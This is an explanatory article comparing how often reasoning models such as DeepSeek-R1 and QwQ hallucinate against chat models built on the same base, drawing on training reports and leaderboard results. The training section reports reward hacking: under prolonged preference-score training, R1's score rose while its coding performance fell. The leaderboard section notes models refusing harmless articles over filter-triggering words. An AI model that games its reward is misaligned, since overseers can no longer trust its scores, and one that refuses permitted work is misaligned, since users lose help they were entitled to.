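# Hallucination in Reasoning Models and in Chat Models Built on the Same Base

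## Two post-trainings of one base model, and what counts as a hallucination

In early 2025, the software company Vectara used its own test to measure how often two DeepSeek models hallucinated when summarizing supplied articles. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, found hallucinations in 14.3% of summaries by the reasoning model R1 and 3.9% of those by the chat model V3. DeepSeek built both models from the same network, so the difference must come from how it trained that network afterwards or from how Vectara counted hallucinations.

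A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. This pretraining produces the base model, which has learned most of the facts the finished model will be able to recall but does not consistently respond to questions with answers. All later training is post-training. Some developers post-train one base model in two different ways, producing an ordinary conversational model and a reasoning model, which writes a long reasoning trace before its final answer. The conversational model is the reasoning model's "chat sibling".

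Post-training works by imitation or by reinforcement learning. In imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses. Distillation is imitation training on responses written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from preferences. In that case, people or another model compare pairs of responses, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict the winner. Its prediction becomes the score. The scores can also come from an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A program can check that by comparing a number with an answer key or by running code against tests.

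### From DeepSeek-V3-Base to V3 and R1

The shared base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and uses 37 billion of them to produce each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), made the chat model V3 from it in two steps.

DeepSeek first trained the model to imitate about 1.5 million examples. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an earlier DeepSeek chat model drafted the responses and human annotators checked them. For mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles, DeepSeek started with responses from an internal version of R1, which were accurate but overthought, too long and badly formatted. To keep the accuracy without the length, it trained expert models for individual domains on both ordinary and R1-style responses, had them write new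 solutions, and kept the good ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Programs scored its work by checking mathematical answers and running code, and a reward model scored everything else, including free-form answers with a known solution and stories, which have no single correct answer.

The chat model was also trained with outcome rewards, and it had already learned from a model related to R1. This pair is therefore not a clean comparison between a plain chat model and a reward-trained one.

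R1 itself began with an experiment. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, with no imitation training first, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model wrote sixteen responses to each question. A response earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. Nothing in the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then compared each response with the rest of its group:

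A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for response i, and A_i is its advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that response. Suppose all sixteen responses have the right format and four of them are correct. The format reward adds the same amount to every response, so it cancels out. The accuracy reward has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other twelve about −0.58. An honest "I don't know" is one of those twelve, because it does not match the answer key.

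Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, was hard to read, and did less well at writing and open-domain questions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to address these faults.

Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned V3-Base on a small set of worked solutions, numbering in the thousands. They took solutions written by R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and recast them in a conversational first person with help from human annotators and V3. They then used reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, plus a bonus for the share of words in the trace that were in the right language.

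For the third stage, the team went back to the base model. The second-stage model wrote solutions to a large set of reasoning problems, and the team kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual question answering, translation and other general tasks, partly reused from V3's imitation data, and fine-tuned V3-Base on all of it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study of the model's reasoning, also describes this stage as a fresh start from V3-Base.

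The fourth stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. The model still received outcome rewards on reasoning problems. Guo and colleagues added general prompts, with preference-based scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, only in the last 400 steps. They kept this part short because longer training on preference scores led to reward hacking, in which the score kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

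Because the third stage restarted from the base model, the released R1 did not inherit the weights that earlier outcome rewards had shaped. It was instead trained to imitate text that the earlier model had generated and a correctness check had filtered. Only the fourth stage applied outcome rewards to the weights that DeepSeek released, and those rewards covered mathematics, code, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles, not summarising articles. If outcome rewards made R1's summaries less faithful, the effect must have spilled over from other tasks or come through the text used for imitation.

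Some details of R1's training, apart from outcome rewards, could have encouraged it to add to a source text. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning traces in its general examples to begin with the user's whole situation, including unstated needs. To produce training data for the helpfulness reward model, V3 compared pairs of responses. DeepSeek instructed it to consider accuracy, relevance and concision, and also to look for important missing information that would improve an answer, but gave it no rule about keeping to a supplied text. Nobody has shown that either detail changed R1's summaries, and V3's own preference training may have used similar instructions, since DeepSeek built R1's reward models on V3's pipeline. Still, these details are reasons not to assume that outcome rewards account for the whole difference between R1 and V3.

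The scores that Guo and colleagues give for each stage also show that the final round of training changed how R1 writes for users far more than it changed R1's mathematics. Between the third stage and the finished model, accuracy on AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model picks the better of two responses to everyday requests, R1's win rate rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

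The two models also differ in how much post-training they received. V3's took about 5,000 GPU-hours, excluding earlier research and trial runs. R1's took 147,000, including 101,000 for R1-Zero.

### Qwen2.5 and the two QwQ models

Alibaba's Qwen team made a similar pair from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model of about 32 billion parameters from a series pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes in fair detail how the team trained the chat sibling, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model first learned to imitate more than a million examples, including step-by-step mathematical solutions. Then this chat model, too, learned from a signal about correctness. The team sampled responses to new questions in mathematics, coding, logic and instruction-following, and paired those that passed its quality checks with those that failed. It used about 150,000 such pairs for direct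 preference optimisation, which makes the better response in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely without a separate reward model.

The last stage of the chat model's training was reinforcement learning against a reward model. Under the criterion of "truthfulness", the people and programs labelling the data for that reward model were to mark down information that was false or "unsupported by the given data". Conciseness was a separate criterion. The training therefore directly penalised the unsupported additions that a faithfulness test of summaries counts.

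Much less is public about the reasoning models. Qwen released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, and the sample code in its *QwQ 32B Preview* includes a standing instruction to think step by step. Qwen called it an experimental research model and warned that it might switch languages unexpectedly or get stuck in reasoning loops. QwQ-32B followed in March 2025. Qwen's model card lists Qwen2.5-32B as the base and describes the post-training as "Supervised Finetuning and Reinforcement Learning". In the launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), Qwen credited the model's results to reinforcement learning on top of a strong foundation model.

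Alibaba has not released the imitation examples for either QwQ model or said how many there were. NVIDIA's catalogue page for the later model, *qwen / qwq-32b*, lists the training data, collection method and labelling method as "Unknown". Even less is known about the Preview, the version that Vectara compared with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Alibaba has published no recipe for it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its training used outcome rewards. Assuming that it followed DeepSeek's recipe would be guesswork. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls that recipe the clearest documentation of how to post-train a reasoning model and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow it, but Qwen 3 came after the Preview.

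### What a shared base holds fixed

Models post-trained from the same base share their pretraining text, architecture and size. The higher hallucination rate of R1 compared with V3 therefore can't be explained by less pretraining data or a smaller network. A comparison between models from different companies can't rule out either explanation.

Everything else can differ, starting with the imitation data. Nearly half of R1's 800,000 examples were mathematics, and these averaged about 6,100 tokens each, whereas DeepSeek aimed for brevity in V3's reasoning examples. Preference tuning also differs in its criteria, amount and place in the training sequence. The outcome reward differs too, though only in degree between the two DeepSeek models. All of these shape output style, which can affect a hallucination count by itself. A summary that adds background and colour makes more statements than a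 bare one, and each extra statement may go beyond the source.

Finally, the evaluator chooses the decoding settings, which are separate from training. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Guo and colleagues found that greedy decoding made long-output reasoning models repeat themselves and made their scores unstable, so they tested R1 at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen recommends the same temperature for QwQ-32B and warns of "endless repetitions" under greedy decoding. Running both models at temperature zero therefore gives them the same setting but takes the reasoning model outside its recommended range, while following each developer's advice may mean running them under different settings.

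An outcome reward is therefore one of several differences between siblings, so a gap between them does not show that the reward caused it. Distilled models help somewhat to separate the causes. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six smaller models on R1's 800,000 examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also notes that these models learned by imitating R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the most useful here because it started from the same Qwen2.5-32B base as the chat model and QwQ-32B. If it hallucinates much more than its chat sibling, then imitating a reasoning model's text is enough to produce a gap, whether or not direct reward training would add to it.

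Some distilled models allow a less clean comparison. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen versions started from Qwen2.5-Math, a base specialised for mathematics, so they do not share a base with the general-purpose chat models of the same size. The 70-billion-parameter version started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, so it had already been through that model's post-training before its own.

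### Three failures under one name

"Hallucination" covers at least three kinds of failure, and a model can be prone to one without being prone to the others.

An unfaithful statement is one that a supplied source text does not support, whether or not it is true. A factual error is a false statement about the world. A statement can be one without being the other. Suppose an article says a bridge opened in 1931, but it opened in 1932. A summary that repeats 1931 is faithful but contains a factual error, while one that gives 1932 instead is accurate but unfaithful. Summarising tests check for unfaithful statements, and tests that ask questions without supplying a text check for factual errors.

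The third failure is answering when the model should abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because the model lacks the information or because the question has no definite answer. For example, a model without information about an obscure chemist's birthday can say that it doesn't know or produce a plausible date. The date will almost certainly be a factual error, but the model's first mistake is giving a date at all. Adding the missing fact would fix this one error, while abstaining whenever the information is missing would prevent all similar errors.

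Some unfaithful statements do little harm. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes a two-sentence article that only names the hosts of the television programme *Weekly Idol*. R1's summary called it a South Korean show, which is true but not mentioned in the article. Vectara classed the addition as a benign hallucination, a category from FaithBench, a benchmark for hallucinations in summaries. A benign hallucination is unfaithful to the source but supported by world knowledge or common sense, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. In another of Vectara's examples, police found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that the plants were cannabis. The inference is safe, though a newspaper might prefer the original wording for legal reasons.

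Whether such cases should count depends on what the summary is for. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract or a medical record may want nothing added from outside the document. For a casual reader, the added "South Korean" helps a little. A hallucination rate that includes benign cases measures how strictly a model keeps to its source, so a model that seldom states falsehoods can still have a high rate.

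### One set of answers, four scores

The denominator of a hallucination rate matters as much as which failures are counted. Vectara's rate is a share of summaries, so a summary with one unsupported adjective counts the same as one that is entirely invented. Question answering has several possible denominators, and changing the denominator can reverse a ranking of models.

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions, all of which have an answer. Model A attempts every one and gets 30 right and 70 wrong. Model B gets 25 right and 35 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

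| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers over all questions | 30/100 = 30% | 25/100 = 25% | A |
| Wrong answers over all questions | 70/100 = 70% | 35/100 = 35% | B |
| Wrong answers over questions attempted | 70/100 = 70% | 35/60 = 58.3% | B |
| Wrong answers over all questions not answered correctly | 70/70 = 100% | 35/75 = 46.7% | B |

A leads on accuracy, and B leads on the other three measures. A developer who selects for accuracy will keep A, although A gives twice as many false answers. B's error rate is half of A's over all questions, but only about a sixth lower over the questions each model attempted.

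Each error measure has a limitation. The rate of wrong answers over all questions can be low because a model hardly ever answers. The rate over attempted questions can be low because a model answers only the few questions it finds easiest. The last measure shows what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but not how often that happens. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would score 100% on it, as A does.

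## Leaderboard measurements on summarising a supplied text

The rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3 come from Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a public ranking of language models that the company has run since 2023. Models summarise supplied articles as a proxy for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes an answer from documents found by a search. Summaries suit automatic checking because the article contains everything the model is allowed to state, so a checker can look for unfaithful statements without having to determine which statements are true.

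### From an article to a hallucination rate

Vectara sent each model the same 1,000 short documents, most of them from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories. The prompt told the model that it was a chat bot answering questions from data, instructed it to rely "solely" on the passage provided, and asked for a concise summary covering the core information. Vectara set the temperature to 0 for all models, although DeepSeek and Qwen both advise against greedy decoding for their reasoning models.

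Some models refused some documents, often because a harmless article contained a word that triggered a content filter. Vectara kept only the 831 documents that every model had summarised and threw out answers of a word or two. Every model's rate on this leaderboard therefore covers the same documents, and refusing difficult articles could not lower it.

A classifier, HHEM-2.1, then scored each summary against its article from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, which Vectara counts as hallucinated. It doesn't measure the quality of the summaries. Vectara acknowledges that a program that copied sentences from the article would have a rate of zero.

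### Four pairs on the original board

In its follow-up post on R1, Vectara compared four reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. The table below adds the average summary lengths from the August 2025 leaderboard and a 95% confidence interval for each gap, calculated from the 831 articles.

| Chat model | Rate | Words | Reasoning model | Rate | Words | Gap in points (95% interval) |
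|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 88 | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 77 | 10.4 (7.7 to 13.1) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | 68 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% | 202 | 13.1 (10.3 to 15.9) |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 78 | o1 | 2.4% | 73 | 0.9 (−0.4 to 2.2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp | 1.3% | 60 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Exp | 1.8% | 73 | 0.5 (−0.7 to 1.7) |

The interval shows how far the gap might move if Vectara had happened to pick different articles of the same kind. For DeepSeek, the rates correspond to about 119 hallucinated summaries by R1 and 32 by V3, and the calculation is:

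0.104 ± 1.96 × √(0.143 × 0.857 / 831 + 0.039 × 0.961 / 831) = 0.104 ± 0.027

The measured gap is more than seven standard errors from zero, so sampling noise cannot explain it. The formula treats the two sets of summaries as independent, although both models summarised the same articles. This makes little difference, because even the widest possible interval, which assumes that no article led both models to hallucinate, runs from 7.6 to 13.2 points. The gap could still reflect a bias in the judge, since a classifier that was stricter with R1's style would be stricter on any set of articles. Language models acting as judges also gave R1 a higher hallucination rate than V3 in Vectara's first report, but by little more than one percentage point.

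The Qwen gap is just as far outside the range expected from chance. The OpenAI and Google gaps could be due to chance, since both intervals include zero. Those two pairs are also weaker evidence about models built on the same base, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 and GPT-4o share one, and the Gemini models are paired mainly on the basis of their names. Vectara concluded in its first report that it was too early to say whether reasoning models in general hallucinate more.

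R1 wrote shorter summaries than V3, so longer output does not explain its higher hallucination rate. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote three times as much as the chat model built on the same base, and the extra length may account for part of the gap between their rates.

Vectara reported nearly equal median HHEM scores for the two models' summaries, 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, but means of 0.82 and 0.92. A typical R1 summary was therefore about as well supported as a typical V3 summary, and a minority of poor ones lowered R1's average. Vectara guessed that many of these were borderline cases, partly because R1's scores had a standard deviation of 0.23 and V3's only 0.06.

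Those numbers do not establish that R1's hallucinated summaries were borderline. If those summaries averaged about 0.3, which is not borderline, and the rest about 0.9, R1's mean and standard deviation would still be close to the published ones. V3's published figures also conflict with each other. With a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, at most 2.4% of scores can lie below 0.5, even allowing for rounding, but V3's hallucination rate was 3.9%. (The 2.4% comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far below its mean.) Either one of the published statistics is wrong, or Vectara calculated them from different summaries or with a different cut-off.

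Elsewhere on Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard, reasoning models did not always hallucinate more than chat models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, had a hallucination rate of 0.8%, among the lowest on the board. Two chat models with no reasoning training did much worse, with rates of 16.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 14.8% for Google's small Gemma 7B.

Several entries are hybrids, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Vectara ran all six Qwen 3 models with thinking switched off, and their hallucination rates were between 2.2% and 4.4%. The 32-billion-parameter version, whose training had included reasoning, scored 2.8%, slightly lower than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This suggests that reasoning training need not make a model hallucinate more in summaries written without a trace, but it doesn't show what happens in summaries written with one. Vectara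 lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes, at 4.4% without thinking and 4.5% with it.

IBM's Granite models allow a rough comparison between successive releases. Vectara ran Granite 3.2 with thinking on, and the 8-billion-parameter version had a hallucination rate of 8.7%, against 8.6% for Granite 3.1 at the same size. At 2 billion parameters, the rates were 16.5% for Granite 3.2 and 15.7% for Granite 3.1. The test used 831 articles, too few to distinguish either difference from zero.

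The leaderboard doesn't include the finished QwQ-32B or the distilled model that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5-32B, both of which would have helped to explain the large gaps. Its results therefore can't show whether imitating R1's text is enough to raise the hallucination rate.

### DeepSeek's later releases

DeepSeek went on to update both V3 and R1, and the same board tracked the results.

| Model | Released | Hallucination rate | Average words |
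|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.9% | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 14.3% | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 8.0% | 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 7.7% | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 5.5% | 78 |

The March chat model and the May reasoning model had no measurable difference in hallucination rate. The reasoning model's rate was 0.3 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The earlier gap closed because R1's rate fell by 6.6 points and the chat model's rose by 4.1, so the chat model's increase accounts for almost two-fifths of the change. Both changes are too large to be sampling noise.

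All four models from V3 to R1-0528 appear to have started from the same base. The Chinese AI blog 苏米客, relaying DeepSeek's announcement, reported that V3-0324 used the same base as V3. NVIDIA's catalogue page for R1-0528 lists DeepSeek-V3-Base as the model's base. Changes in post-training are therefore the most likely cause of both shifts, provided that Vectara ran the models the same way each time.

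DeepSeek made the March chat model more like R1. According to the announcement as 苏米客 relayed it, the company used reinforcement learning techniques from R1's training to improve reasoning. In its model card, DeepSeek reported that accuracy rose from 39.6% to 59.4% on AIME, the school mathematics competition, and from 59.1% to 68.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Under Chinese writing, it listed a style "aligned with the R1 writing style".

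The rise in V3-0324's hallucination rate is equally consistent with two explanations, because DeepSeek changed both the training and the style at once. Training for correct answers may make a model less faithful to a text, or HHEM may penalise R1's manner of writing. The style change may not fully apply here, since DeepSeek described it for Chinese and Vectara's articles are in English. In either case, the update shows that a chat model can lose faithfulness without starting to write a reasoning trace before its answers.

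The hallucination rate fell by almost half, however, between R1 and the May reasoning model, R1-0528. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, quotes DeepSeek's model card as attributing the newer model's gains in reasoning to "increased computational resources" and new algorithmic techniques in post-training. The model also reasoned at length, averaging 23,000 tokens per AIME question according to NVIDIA. More reasoning training therefore does not always make summaries less faithful.

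DeepSeek had listed "Reduced hallucinations" among the improvements in its release note, but gave no figure and did not explain how it achieved this. *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025), a product page from 302.AI, which resells access to models, puts the reduction at 45–50% but does not name the test. Vectara's two rates imply a reduction of 46%, which is within that range. R1-0528's summaries were nearly twice as long as R1's, so the reduction did not come from writing less.

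R1-0528 weakens the case that outcome rewards inevitably make summaries less faithful, but the rewards may still have contributed to R1's original hallucination rate. DeepSeek may have added training specifically against hallucination, which could have offset any harm from the rewards. It may also have changed the imitation data. The published description is too general to tell these possibilities apart.

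DeepSeek-V3.1 has both a chat and a reasoning mode, and Vectara does not say in its notes on calling DeepSeek's models which one it used, so the 5.5% hallucination rate cannot be counted as a result for either type of model. The rate is lower than those of the March and May releases, and its difference from the original V3's 3.9% is within sampling error.

### The harder board of November 2025

By late 2025 many models had bunched near the top of the original leaderboard. In November Vectara replaced it with a larger and harder test of over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The articles cover law, medicine, finance, technology, sport and other fields, and Vectara classed roughly half of them as highly complex. The easy texts include a news feature about panic attacks, and the difficult ones include a page from a chip manual explaining which pins determine how a device starts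 up.

The new prompt is also stricter. It limits a summary to 20% of the original's length, requires it to keep the passage's tone, and includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Additions such as R1's "South Korean" in the *Weekly Idol* summary would break an explicit rule. If a text is unreadable or insufficient, the model must reply with a set sentence saying it cannot summarise the text.

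Vectara also now calculates each model's hallucination rate over all the articles that model summarised, whereas the old leaderboard used only articles that every model had summarised. A model that refuses to summarise the hardest articles can therefore gain an advantage. To limit this, Vectara reports the answer rate alongside the hallucination rate and restricted its list of the 25 best models to those that answered at least 95% of the time.

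Rates were generally much higher than before. Vectara reported that R1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b all exceeded 10%, and Google's new Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's was only a little higher.

Some of these reasoning models had done well on the August board's short news articles, where gpt-oss-120b scored 2.4%, Grok 4 scored 4.8%, and GPT-5 scored between 1.4% and 4.9% depending on its reasoning setting. On the new board, all three exceeded 10%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%. Long or technical documents may therefore be especially hard for reasoning models. However, the new board changed the prompt and the denominator as well as the articles, and Vectara found that rates generally rose with both length and complexity. Vectara also did not publish a matching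 list of chat models above 10%, so its examples do not establish that reasoning models as a group did worse.

The announcement gives no direct repeat of the original comparison, because it names V3.2, a much later model, where a comparison with R1 would need V3. The same problem affects a more recent analysis by CodingFleet, a company that sells access to AI models, which used a copy of the board from May 2026. CodingFleet argued that reasoning raises hallucination in every model family, a "reasoning tax", and offered three comparisons:

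| Model treated as non-reasoning | Rate | Model treated as reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 7% | GPT-5, high reasoning | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | DeepSeek-R1 | 11.3% |
| Grok 3 | 5.8% | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 20.2% |

The models in each row belong to different generations, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The differences may reflect newer data, a different base or better training against hallucination. In the OpenAI row, the reasoning model is the older of the two, and CodingFleet notes that the leaderboard had no entry for the ordinary version of GPT-5.4.

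The newer entries do not form pairs either. In CodingFleet's copy, the rate was 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 8.6% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 9.3% for GPT-5.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The table does not show which mode Vectara used for any of them. The company hosting a model may also affect its rate slightly. CodingFleet lists V3.2 at 5.8% through one provider and 6.3% through another, but at 5.3% in its own comparison. These differences are too small to explain R1's original gap with V3, but they are a reason not to read much into half a percentage point.

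R1's 11.3% is lower than its 14.3% on the original board, even though the articles were harder. The explicit ban on outside knowledge might have helped, since many of R1's additions in 2025 came from such knowledge. The newer entry may also refer to R1-0528, which a hosting company might offer simply as R1, in which case the two figures would be for different models.

### Other tests with a supplied text

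R1-0528, the updated reasoning model, does much better on a separate benchmark. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from Vectara, introduced FaithJudge, an LLM judge that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people before it grades a new response. Its leaderboard covers summaries, answers to questions about a text, and descriptions of structured data. The accompanying *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 9.78% for R1-0528, compared with 15.85% for GPT-4o and 16.44% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On the HHEM board, R1-0528's rate was five times GPT-4o's, so a reasoning model's ranking can depend heavily on the test. These results do not measure a sibling gap, because the two boards use different tasks and judges and the poster does not include V3.

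Researchers at the University of Hong Kong tested V3 and R1 in Chinese. In HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, they scored 37 models separately on factual hallucination and on faithfulness to the context, with higher scores meaning better control. *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), also from the university, gives V3 80 points for faithfulness and R1 68. R1 did slightly better on factual hallucination, with 52 points to V3's 49.

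The faithfulness result agrees in direction with Vectara's, and a different group obtained it in a different language. However, it may rest on very few questions. Every faithfulness score in the table is a multiple of four, as it would be if the test had 25 questions marked right or wrong. In that case, V3 passed 20 and R1 passed 17, and a difference of three questions could easily be chance. The table clearly lists four models both with and without thinking. With thinking on, Claude 4 Opus, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Grok 3 also scored lower on faithfulness, by four to eight points, while Qwen 3 scored the same.

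HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* draws a more positive conclusion about reasoning models from its overall ranking, describing them as better at avoiding hallucinations. The ranking averages scores for the two kinds of hallucination, so a gain in factual accuracy can hide a loss of faithfulness. For the DeepSeek pair, even the average favours the chat model, by 65 points to 60.

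*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested a different aspect of faithfulness, whether V3 and R1 would follow a supplied passage that was wrong. The researchers took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and had GPT-4o-mini write a false passage and a matching false answer for each, as well as irrelevant passages. When the passage was correct or false, they checked whether the model's response contained the passage's answer. When it was irrelevant, they counted how often the model declined to answer.

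| Passage supplied | What counts | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Response contains the correct answer | 69% | 70% |
| False | Response contains the false answer | 78% | 78% |
| Irrelevant | Model declines to answer | 93% | 94% |

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gives an example in which a passage claims that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. R1's reasoning trace included the points that Oslo lies much further south and that the passage might be mistaken, but R1 followed the text and answered "Oslo". Its responses averaged about 200 tokens with a correct passage, 219 with a false one and 1,311 with an irrelevant one. When the passage was irrelevant, R1 almost always declined to answer.

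These results can differ from Vectara's without contradicting them because the two tests measure different behaviour. A response passes the false-passage test if it contains the expected answer, whatever else it contains. R1 could answer "Oslo", add two facts from memory and receive full credit, whereas HHEM might mark a summary with the same additions as hallucinated. The experiment is evidence that R1 does not overrule a source more often than V3 does, but it does not measure how much either model adds to one.

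The experiment is also small, with 100 questions per model. The margin of error on the difference is about 13 points for correct passages and 11 for false ones, so even on the behaviour it does measure, the experiment could have missed a gap as large as Vectara's. The margin for irrelevant passages is smaller, about 7 points, so at least on these questions, R1 was not much more likely than V3 to invent an answer when the text lacked one.

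A further experiment in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested how far R1 would follow misleading examples. The researchers gave it 32 short texts labelled as positive or negative in sentiment, varied how many of the labels were wrong, and asked it to label another text without further instructions. R1 gave the conventional answer 98% of the time when all the labels were right, 74% when half were wrong, and 6% when all were wrong, because it had adopted the reversed labels. Its reasoning was longest when three-quarters of the labels were wrong, and in one such case R1 settled on a theory that the labels depended on how many times the letter "e" appeared. The experiment did not include V3, so it shows only that reasoning did not stop R1 from putting the supplied material ahead of its own knowledge.

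*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 did better than V3 on CHASE-QA, a test of answering questions from long texts, with accuracies of 45.2% and 33.8% respectively. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored 63.2%. Many of R1's errors were incomplete answers. Accuracy on such questions depends on finding and combining the right passages. A reasoning trace may help with that, but a model can get better at it and still add details that no passage contains.

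## Human and automated checks on those measurements

The gap between R1 and V3 on Vectara's leaderboard is too large to be sampling noise, but it depends on one classifier, one cut-off for its scores, and a definition that counts any unsupported detail as a hallucination. A fault in any of these could create or enlarge a gap. Vectara also has a stake in the result, because it describes HHEM-2.1, the leaderboard's classifier, as its commercial model.

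### Replacing the judge

In its first report on R1, Vectara also graded R1's and V3's summaries using a method from FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark in which several language models judge whether a response keeps to a supplied document. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Vectara published a failure rate for each pair of judges. The intervals below for the LLM judges are based on an assumed 1,000 summaries per model, because V3's three rates are consistent with 30, 20 and 27 failures out of about 1,003.

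| Judge | R1 | V3 | Ratio | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 3.7 | 10.4 (7.7 to 13.1) |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.5 | 1.4 (−0.3 to 3.0) |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 1.6 | 1.1 (−0.3 to 2.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.4 | 1.2 (−0.4 to 2.8) |

With three pairs of language models as judges, R1's hallucination rate is about one and a half times V3's instead of nearly four times. All three of these smaller gaps are within sampling error, although Vectara wrote that R1 hallucinated at "significantly higher rates" under every method. R1's rate is higher with every pair, but this agreement adds little evidence because the pairs graded the same summaries and any two of them share a judge.

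The intervals are somewhat too wide if both models failed on the same articles. With GPT-4o and Claude as judges, about 44 of R1's summaries and about 30 of V3's failed. If at least 12 articles were on both lists, the gap would be just statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Vectara does not report the overlap, so the smaller gap could be real, but these figures don't establish it.

The two methods rank o1 and GPT-4o in opposite order. HHEM gave o1 the higher hallucination rate, 2.4% against 1.5%. Every pair of LLM judges gave o1 the lower rate, for example 1.00% against 1.49% with GPT-4o and Claude as judges. The one pair without an OpenAI model also gave o1 the lower rate, 1.39% against 1.89%, so the result isn't simply due to GPT-4o favouring another OpenAI model. The differences under both methods are too small to mean much, with the LLM judges separating the models by only about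 five summaries in a thousand.

Vectara suggested that HHEM is more sensitive than LLM judges, and that the judges detect a large increase such as R1's but miss a slight one such as o1's. The numbers are equally consistent with HHEM penalising something in reasoning models' summaries that other judges treat as harmless. People would need to read the summaries to determine which explanation is right.

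### The cut-off at 0.5

HHEM scores each summary, and the leaderboard counts a summary as a hallucination if its score is below 0.5. Suppose one model's summaries all score 0.90, while 86% of another model's summaries score 0.90 and the other 14% score 0.45. Both models have a median score of 0.90, but their hallucination rates are 0% and 14%. If the lower-scoring summaries had scored 0.55, both rates would be 0%.

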